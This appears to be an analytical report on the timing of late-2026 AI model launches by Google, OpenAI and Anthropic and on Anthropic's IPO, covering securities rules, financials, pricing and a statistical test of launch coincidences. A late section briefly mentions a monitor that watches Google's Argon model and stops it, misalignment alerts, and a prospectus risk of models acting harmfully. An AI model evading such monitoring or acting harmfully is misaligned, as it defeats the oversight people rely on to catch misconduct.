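US law limits how a company may promote its shares before a sale. The SEC interprets promotion broadly, so publicity that never mentions the shares can count as an illegal offer if it stirs up interest in them. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google's IPO, and Google added the text to its prospectus.

The limits loosen as the sale approaches:

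| Period | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|
| June 1 to October 26 | Publish a bare notice of the planned sale; meet large institutional investors privately |
| October 26 to November 10 | Make spoken offers; circulate the draft prospectus and short factual notices |
| November 10 to November 18 | Hold the roadshow; send investors other written material, under conditions |
| From November 18 | Complete sales |

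A separate exemption, Rule 169 under the Securities Act of 1933, covers ordinary product news. A company that is not yet public may keep releasing factual information about its business and products if it has regularly released the same kind of information in a similar way. The information must be meant for customers and suppliers and published by the people who normally publish it. The exemption does not cover forecasts or anything about the share sale.

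Anthropic could therefore announce a new model with its prices and test scores, as it had done many times, but it could not safely publish a blog post arguing that Carbon's first place would not hurt Anthropic's revenue. It could make that argument to large investors in person, or in an amended prospectus, where it would be legally liable for what it said.

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 fits the exemption well. It also answered Carbon more convincingly than any statement to investors could have, because Fable 5.2 scored higher. Google could promote Carbon as it liked because it was not selling shares. OpenAI had less freedom, since it too had registered for an IPO, according to Parameter, which does not give a date.

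### Competition in the prospectus

The prospectus lists competition among its risks, but reporters paid more attention to other risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, treated the competition warning as routine and gave more space to the danger of Anthropic's own models acting harmfully and to the company's legal fight with the Pentagon. *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) had a similar emphasis.

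Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found a much stronger claim about rivals, that Anthropic expects to lose to them unless it can "close the loop", meaning have its AI do most of the work of building better AI. On this reading, closing the loop is Anthropic's central business plan. An investor who accepts that should care less about which model leads in a given month than about which company is improving fastest. A technical lead would also be harder to hold if several companies closed the loop at about the same time.

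Anthropic strengthened this part of the prospectus on November 2, writing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, describes the threshold as roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, driven substantially by AI doing the research. Anthropic said no current model had crossed it.

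The filing gave mixed evidence on whether Anthropic's customers would stay. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total. Roughly 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million in the previous twelve months. But customers of that size can afford to test every new model, and many buy through cloud marketplaces, which make switching easy because they also sell rival models, often under the same contract. These marketplaces supplied 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

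Parekh, citing The Information, reported in early October that Anthropic was ending discounts for large business customers, which suggests it was not under heavy pressure to lower prices. But token prices for mid-tier models were falling at the time, and Anthropic cut the price of Fable in November, so ending the discounts may have simplified its price list more than it raised its average price.

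### The third-quarter results

The November 2 amendment contained Anthropic's accounts for July to September. The first-quarter figures below are Anthropic's half-year totals minus its second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | $1,667 million loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million profit |
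| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $567 million loss |

Revenue was more than twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Percentage growth was bound to slow somewhat at this size, but growth also slowed in dollars: Anthropic added $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to two costs. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

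The computing cost is more relevant to competition, because Anthropic needed that capacity to run and develop its models. If the same capacity had been only 11% cheaper, the saving would have covered the whole loss:

$567 million ÷ $5,000 million ≈ 11%

Anthropic therefore lost money mostly because it grew faster than planned and because of the donation program. The loss is not evidence that rivals had forced it to sell below cost.

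Mowshowitz linked the slower growth to the models. Customers had disliked several versions of Opus, and Fable had data retention problems that Anthropic discusses in the prospectus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was also impressive, but it can explain only a little of the slowdown because OpenAI began releasing it on September 3, with four weeks of the quarter left. The complaints about Opus could explain more. Mowshowitz also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in summer.

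Anthropic's later figures show no further slowdown. Its annualized revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, rose from about $71 billion in late September to about $81 billion at the end of October. That 14% rise in a little over a month would compound to nearly 50% over three months, close to the third quarter's rate. Argon's general release and Terra both came in October. But the October figure cannot show whether Carbon took customers from Claude, because the public could not use Carbon until November 10.

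### Google as rival, shareholder and supplier

Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and rents it computers. The filings confirm all of this and give the amounts.

| Google's tie to Anthropic | Amount |
|---|---|
| Projected stake after the sale | 13.7% |
| Option to buy shares at the IPO price | $10 billion |
| Funding that Google can link to revenue targets | $30 billion |
| Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud | about $121.3 billion |

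EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google holds Class N shares, which give it a share of Anthropic's economic value but generally no vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Google therefore gains when Anthropic's shares rise but cannot use its stake to direct the company.

Google's stake was worth roughly $145 billion at the final price. This estimate is based on Parekh's figure of about $1 trillion for Anthropic's value at $78 a share, before counting stock options, scaled up to $83. A 10% fall in the price would have cost Google about $14.5 billion on paper. The same fall would have given Google more shares for any money it invested in the sale, but the benefit on a $10 billion investment would have been only about $1.1 billion.

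The funding linked to revenue gives Google a different incentive, because if Gemini took enough customers from Claude, Anthropic could miss a target and Google might not have to provide some of the $30 billion. Anthropic blacked out the targets, among other terms, so outsiders cannot tell how close it was to missing one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) adds that any shares Google bought under its option would reduce the amount available from a separate financing facility.

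Google supplies Anthropic with cloud computing and TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as Google delivers it. That is more than Anthropic has committed to Amazon ($110.0 billion) or Microsoft ($44.9 billion). Google's cloud business could therefore lose a large customer if Anthropic gets into financial trouble.

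In its October 26 filing, Anthropic reported a $114.5 billion commitment to buy capacity from Google. A week later, it reported that the commitment had grown by $6.8 billion. Google announced Carbon between the two filings. Anthropic may have agreed to the increase before or after that announcement, but either way it committed to buying more capacity from Google while competing with Gemini.

Alphabet's investors would have learned less about this relationship from Alphabet's filings than from Anthropic's prospectus. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the November 10 prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and counted 18 ties, including Google's shareholding and cloud contract. Anthropic and the partner named each other in only four cases, and neither of Google's ties was among them.

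### The price and the first weeks of trading

Late on November 9, banks received a draft of Anthropic's terms with a price range of $70 to $80. Anthropic said within hours that the pricing details were inaccurate but did not say how. It filed a slightly smaller offer the next day.

| Version | Shares | Price per share | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft sent to banks, November 9 | about 867 million | $70 to $80 | up to $69.3 billion |
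| Filed range, November 10 | 825 million | $70 to $78 | up to $64.4 billion |
| Final terms, November 18 | 980 million | $83 | $81.3 billion |

Demand was stronger than the price range implied. Shortly before the pricing, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was telling investors to expect at least $78, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Guidance Reaches $78 or More as Filed Range Holds* (2026). Anthropic then set the price at $83, 6% above the top of the range, and sold 155 million more shares than planned. A company that raises both the price and the number of shares usually has far more orders than it can fill.

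Nearly all the money went to Anthropic. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares, for about $2 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Individual investors were due to get about 20% of the public offering, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to Parekh.

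The shares rose 17% on November 19, their first day of trading, to about $97. The Associated Press called it the biggest IPO ever and put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week the price had dropped below $83, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune, a loss of at least 14% for anyone who bought at the first day's close. By December 4 the shares were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price. Scaling the first-day valuation by the rise in share price puts Anthropic's value that day at about $2.2 trillion.

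### Whether losing first place mattered to investors

Nobody has shown that Carbon's launch affected the sale. Anthropic's shares had no public price until November 19, so any effect in October would have to appear in the valuations investors discussed, the terms of the offer or what analysts wrote.

In early October there was talk of a valuation between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion, but the price range Anthropic filed on November 10 valued it at about $1.26 trillion to $1.4 trillion, counting stock options. Nolan connects the difficult timing to an investigation at Nvidia and to a sell-off in technology shares after the midterm elections, when investors feared stricter regulation of AI, but does not mention Carbon. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% in the week before the roadshow.

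But the sell-off cannot explain the whole fall. According to Parekh, the top valuation under discussion had already dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion before investors responded to the elections by pushing for closer to $1 trillion. Carbon and the news of slower third-quarter growth, which came out at about the same time, could both have contributed to the first drop. In an article published almost five hours before Google announced Carbon, Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets that the growth news had lowered Anthropic's value by about 4%. Investors were therefore already worried about how Claude compared with its rivals.

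Anthropic's amendments after October 28 give no sign that it saw Carbon as a new threat. The changes Rijo and Nolan picked out were the third-quarter accounts, the computing commitments, the warning about accelerating AI research and the price range. Anthropic may not have needed to add anything, because a general warning about competitors would already have covered losing first place on one ranking.

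The test is harder because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before it set the price range and nine days before it set the final price. Investors therefore placed their orders when Anthropic again had the highest-scoring model, which may have helped the sale. But Anthropic had already released the model when it chose the range of $70 to $78, so the release alone does not explain why the final price was higher.

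Google opened Carbon to the public on November 10, about four and a half hours after Anthropic published its price range. Franzen pointed out that Carbon cost less per token than Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The release was a more practical threat to Anthropic's revenue than the October ranking, because customers could now switch. The price of Anthropic's shares still rose over the following week. Google and OpenAI then released stronger models the day before the pricing and on the day itself, but Anthropic still sold its shares above the range.

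The prospectus lists 22 banks as underwriters, the firms that sell the shares on the company's behalf. Their analysts customarily wait 25 days after an IPO before publishing, so their reports, which may provide more detail, are due in mid-December. Among the early commentators, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, focused on money and saw OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", a reference to raising money at a lower valuation than before. Anthropic passed OpenAI's most recent valuation, $1.4 trillion, on its first day of trading.

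## Whether the launches were timed against each other

A company may launch a model when its engineers have finished it, when safety testing ends, when it wants good news for investors or when a rival has just launched one. More than one of these reasons can apply at once. For example, a company could choose the week of a launch based on when safety testing ends, and the day based on the financial calendar.

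Nobody inside Google, OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have said that the company picked a date in these weeks because of a rival. That explanation comes from commentators. The best-sourced inside accounts, Bloomberg's on the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro and the Wall Street Journal's on the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, both blame problems with the model itself, but neither explains why a finished model came out on a particular Wednesday.

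### A rival's launch

The most suspicious timing was on September 22, when OpenAI released two models about 90 minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026), The News International joked that OpenAI seemed to be "watching the clock" and wrote that the rivalry had rarely looked so deliberate. The article's only evidence of deliberate timing is the gap between the releases. OpenAI could not have built and priced two models in that time, but it could have published an announcement it had kept ready.

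Google disclosed in July that it was already training Gemini 4. MindStudio, a software vendor, read this as a signal to investors and competitors, because AI companies usually keep quiet about a model until it is nearly finished. That is plausible, but MindStudio also wrote in the same article that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already on sale, when Google had still not released it by the end of September.

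OpenAI released Terra two days before Google announced Carbon, so Terra cannot have been a response to the announcement. OpenAI could have anticipated the announcement, since Google had announced Argon almost four weeks earlier and promised frequent updates. But Terra, a cheap mid-range model, would have been a strange choice to draw attention from a flagship. OpenAI had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have suited that purpose better.

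Google could have chosen the hour of Carbon's announcement in response to Terra, but two days was not enough time to build or test a model. Google also kept Carbon at the same introductory rate as Argon, twice what OpenAI charged for Terra, although it could have changed the price overnight.

The file name of the picture attached to Kavukcuoglu's announcement includes the digits "102726", which probably stand for October 27. That could be the day Google finished the picture or the day it had first meant to publish. Neither would show when Google settled on that week.

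### Technical readiness

Executives spoke mostly about whether the models were ready. On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call on July 22, with Gemini 3.5 Pro overdue, analysts questioned Sundar Pichai about the delay. According to IT之家's *皮查伊驳斥谷歌AI落后论调，透露Gemini 4将近乎按月迭代* (2026), Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked why Google was releasing models so slowly. Pichai replied that Google's models were still at the frontier in many respects but conceded that they needed to improve at coding. Southern (2026), in *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier*, reported that Pichai thought the next stage of competition required a much larger model, Gemini 4, which Google was then training.

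Ross Sandler of Barclays also asked about the pace. Pichai answered that once Gemini 4 arrived, Google would release new models in the series almost monthly.

Google roughly followed the rhythm Pichai had described three months before Terra came out. It announced Carbon exactly four weeks after Argon and released Neon three weeks after announcing Carbon. Google therefore did not need a rival's launch to prompt a new model in late October, but the plan was not precise enough to determine the exact day.

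Google also had some freedom over when to launch. *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz used Argon to find serious flaws in the programming language PHP on August 19, six weeks before Google announced Argon and eight weeks before anyone could buy it. Wiz may have had an unfinished version, and Google presumably spent part of the interval improving it, but with a usable model in August, Google could still choose among several dates in September.

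### Alphabet's results and the financial calendar

Alphabet published its third-quarter results on October 28, the same day Google announced Carbon. Google posted the announcement at 1 p.m. New York time, and *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion* (Li, 2026) reported the results at 4:03 p.m., just after the stock market closed. Investors therefore had three hours of trading to react to Carbon before they saw the results.

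Google had done much the same in July. Popa and Flynn (2026) introduced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber on July 21, the day before the second-quarter call (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Google also released Gemini 3.6 Flash that week. When analysts challenged Pichai about Google's position, he could point to that model's gain of more than ten points on a coding test. By October, investors had worried about Google's delays for months, and first place on an independent ranking gave the company a good response to those worries.

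This is a better motive for October 28 than Terra's release, but the coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. Both results days were Wednesdays, and Google tends to launch models on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. Five of the nine Wednesdays from September 23 to November 18 were the day of a Google launch or the day after one, so a Wednesday picked at random would have had a slightly better than even chance of a similar overlap.

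Google may have hoped that Carbon would lift Alphabet's shares, but they fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, to $289.95, according to the Associated Press report *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). Revenue was $127.58 billion, slightly below the $127.97 billion that analysts expected. Earnings were $2.12 a share against forecasts of about $3.01, partly because of an $8.7 billion loss on equity investments.

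Huamani quotes Pichai only on revenue, cloud computing and the Gemini app, which had reached a billion users. Cloud revenue had more than doubled to $30.7 billion. Carbon does not appear in the article, and the investor Huamani quotes was more worried about slowing growth in Search.

*谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账* (黄, 2026) treats the launch and the financial results as one story, in which Google regained first place but Wall Street was unimpressed. Capital spending had risen about 114% to $51.4 billion, and free cash flow, the money left after such spending, was negative for the second quarter in a row. A one-point lead on a ranking would not have eased concerns about either.

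Two launches may also have been timed around Anthropic's IPO. OpenAI released Terra on the day Anthropic published its prospectus, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before it set its price range. The case for deliberate timing is stronger for Fable 5.2, because Anthropic controlled both dates and a new top-ranked model was useful at the start of a roadshow. But nothing in the filings connects the launches to the IPO dates, and with so many launches and filings in a few weeks, some were likely to coincide.

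### A test for coincidence

A simple count of days can help test whether the launches fell close together by chance. The period from September 22 to November 18 has 58 days, including both ends. The table lists the days within two days of an OpenAI or Anthropic launch.

| Rival launches | Days in range | Number | Google date in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 22: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | September 22–24 | 3 | – |
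| September 28 and 29: Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | September 26–October 1 | 6 | Argon announced, September 30 |
| October 26: GPT-6.1 Terra | October 24–28 | 5 | Carbon announced, October 28 |
| November 9: Claude Fable 5.2 | November 7–11 | 5 | Carbon's general release, November 10 |
| November 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 15–18 | 4 | Neon released, November 18 |
| Total | | 23 of 58 (40%) | 4 of 5 |

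Google's fifth date, Argon's general release on October 13, was 13 days from the nearest rival launch.

Suppose Google had picked each of its five dates at random. The chance that at least four would fall in the range is:

5 × (23/58)⁴ × (35/58) + (23/58)⁵ ≈ 0.084

That is about 8%, which is low enough to be interesting, but researchers usually want less than 5% before they rule out chance, and five dates is a very small sample. If Google had announced Carbon one day later, only three of the five dates would have counted, and the probability of at least three counting by chance would have been 31%.

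Companies also tend to launch on particular weekdays. All five of Google's dates were Tuesdays or Wednesdays, and the OpenAI and Anthropic launches in the table were on Mondays or Tuesdays. (The date for Sonnet 5.5 is approximate.) Google and rival launches in the same week therefore fell within two days of each other. If Google chose only among Tuesdays and Wednesdays, 10 of its 18 possible days were in range, and the chance rises to 26%.

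The answer also depends on which dates are counted. Google may not have chosen the dates of the two general releases separately, since each came 13 days after the announcement. If so, there would be only three independent dates, all of them near a rival's launch. Starting the count on September 2 instead adds Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google launched a day before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra.

| Google dates included | Chance, all days | Chance, Tuesdays and Wednesdays only |
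|---|---|---|
| Five dates from September 22 (4 of 5 in range) | 8% | 26% |
| Argon and Carbon announcements, Neon release (3 of 3) | 6% | 17% |
| Six dates from September 2 (5 of 6) | 3% | 9% |

None of these counts includes Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released between Carbon's general release and Neon. Adding it to the original five dates would change the 8% to either 4% or 17%, depending on its release date.

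After adjusting for weekdays, the results are compatible with chance. They are also compatible with some deliberate timing, because a test this small would probably fail to detect it.

Close launch dates also don't show whether one company was responding to another. Google launched second in all four close pairs after September 22. It may have been responding, but the order could also result from Google's preference for launching on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, since OpenAI and Anthropic prefer Mondays and Tuesdays.

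Google had probably settled on November 10 for Carbon's general release before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, although the one-day gap makes it look like a response. Google also launched a new benchmark with Artificial Analysis on November 10, and EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026) reports that scientists could apply for six months of free use of Carbon and Argon. Google would have had trouble arranging all of that overnight.

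### Government testing and Google's staged releases

Google gave safety testing as its reason for making customers wait. Kavukcuoglu wrote in October that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, and promised wider access "as soon as possible" without naming a date. Such testing lets the government raise national security concerns while the company can still change the safeguards or delay the release.

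The process was voluntary, but refusing to take part could be risky. The government had used an export control order in June to force Anthropic to switch off two models, and its requests had delayed GPT-5.6. Google had good reason to cooperate whether or not it expected the tests to find anything.

Google also used the restricted stage to adjust its own safeguards. Google DeepMind says Argon is meant to refuse harmful requests but still help with legitimate research that someone could also misuse. It says a separate system monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and stops the model when necessary. Google was also sealing off the environments where it runs high-risk training and tests.

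Members of the Fairwind Program could use the models in the meantime, under close supervision. Cornelißen reports that applicants go through a background check and that partners must keep logs of their use.

Google released Argon and Carbon to the general public exactly 13 days after announcing each. If testers' findings had decided the length, the two gaps might have differed, so the match suggests a fixed schedule, though the weekdays explain part of it. Google announced both models on a Wednesday and released both on a Tuesday, so each gap had to be six days, 13 days, 20 days and so on.

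Neon is harder to explain, because Google released it to everyone at once. Google DeepMind reports that Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro, the test of finding vulnerabilities, and Carbon scored 88.2%. Neon skipped the restricted stage even though it was at least as good as Carbon at this sensitive task. Google may have finished the testing before it announced Neon, or reused safeguards it had already tried on Carbon. In either case, the number of days between announcement and general release is a poor measure of how much testing a model received.

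### Whether the pace weakens testing

Frequent launches leave outsiders little time to study a model. Carbon can work for days on a single task, so a tester with 13 days could run only a few such tasks in sequence, although a large team could run many at once. Some faults may appear only after much longer use. Cornelißen also pointed out that people outside the program could not check Google's claims about Carbon's behavior until they could use the model. They got access eight days before Google released Neon. A company under pressure to launch every month may also treat a test as a formality.

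However, most testing happens before the public hears of a model. Argon was in use at least 55 days before its general release, more than four times as long as its restricted stage. Smaller, more frequent updates can also be easier to test than one large change because testers can concentrate on what is new, and they allow the company to correct a fault within weeks. Google reported far fewer serious misalignment alerts with Carbon than with Argon, for example. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that internal testing could still stop a launch during the race.

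That cancellation matters more than the length of any waiting period, because testing protects users only if a bad result can change the company's plans. It does not show whether a bad result could have changed Google's plans, and Google's two restricted stages both ended on the same schedule.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January, and Anthropic would use the extra time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

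The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so it could not affect the offer price. It could still affect the share price and revenue, so it was more than a gesture. The pause on releases is more relevant to the dispute, because it makes the next launch depend on the quality of a safeguard instead of a date.

The training delay may achieve little by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind Google or OpenAI.
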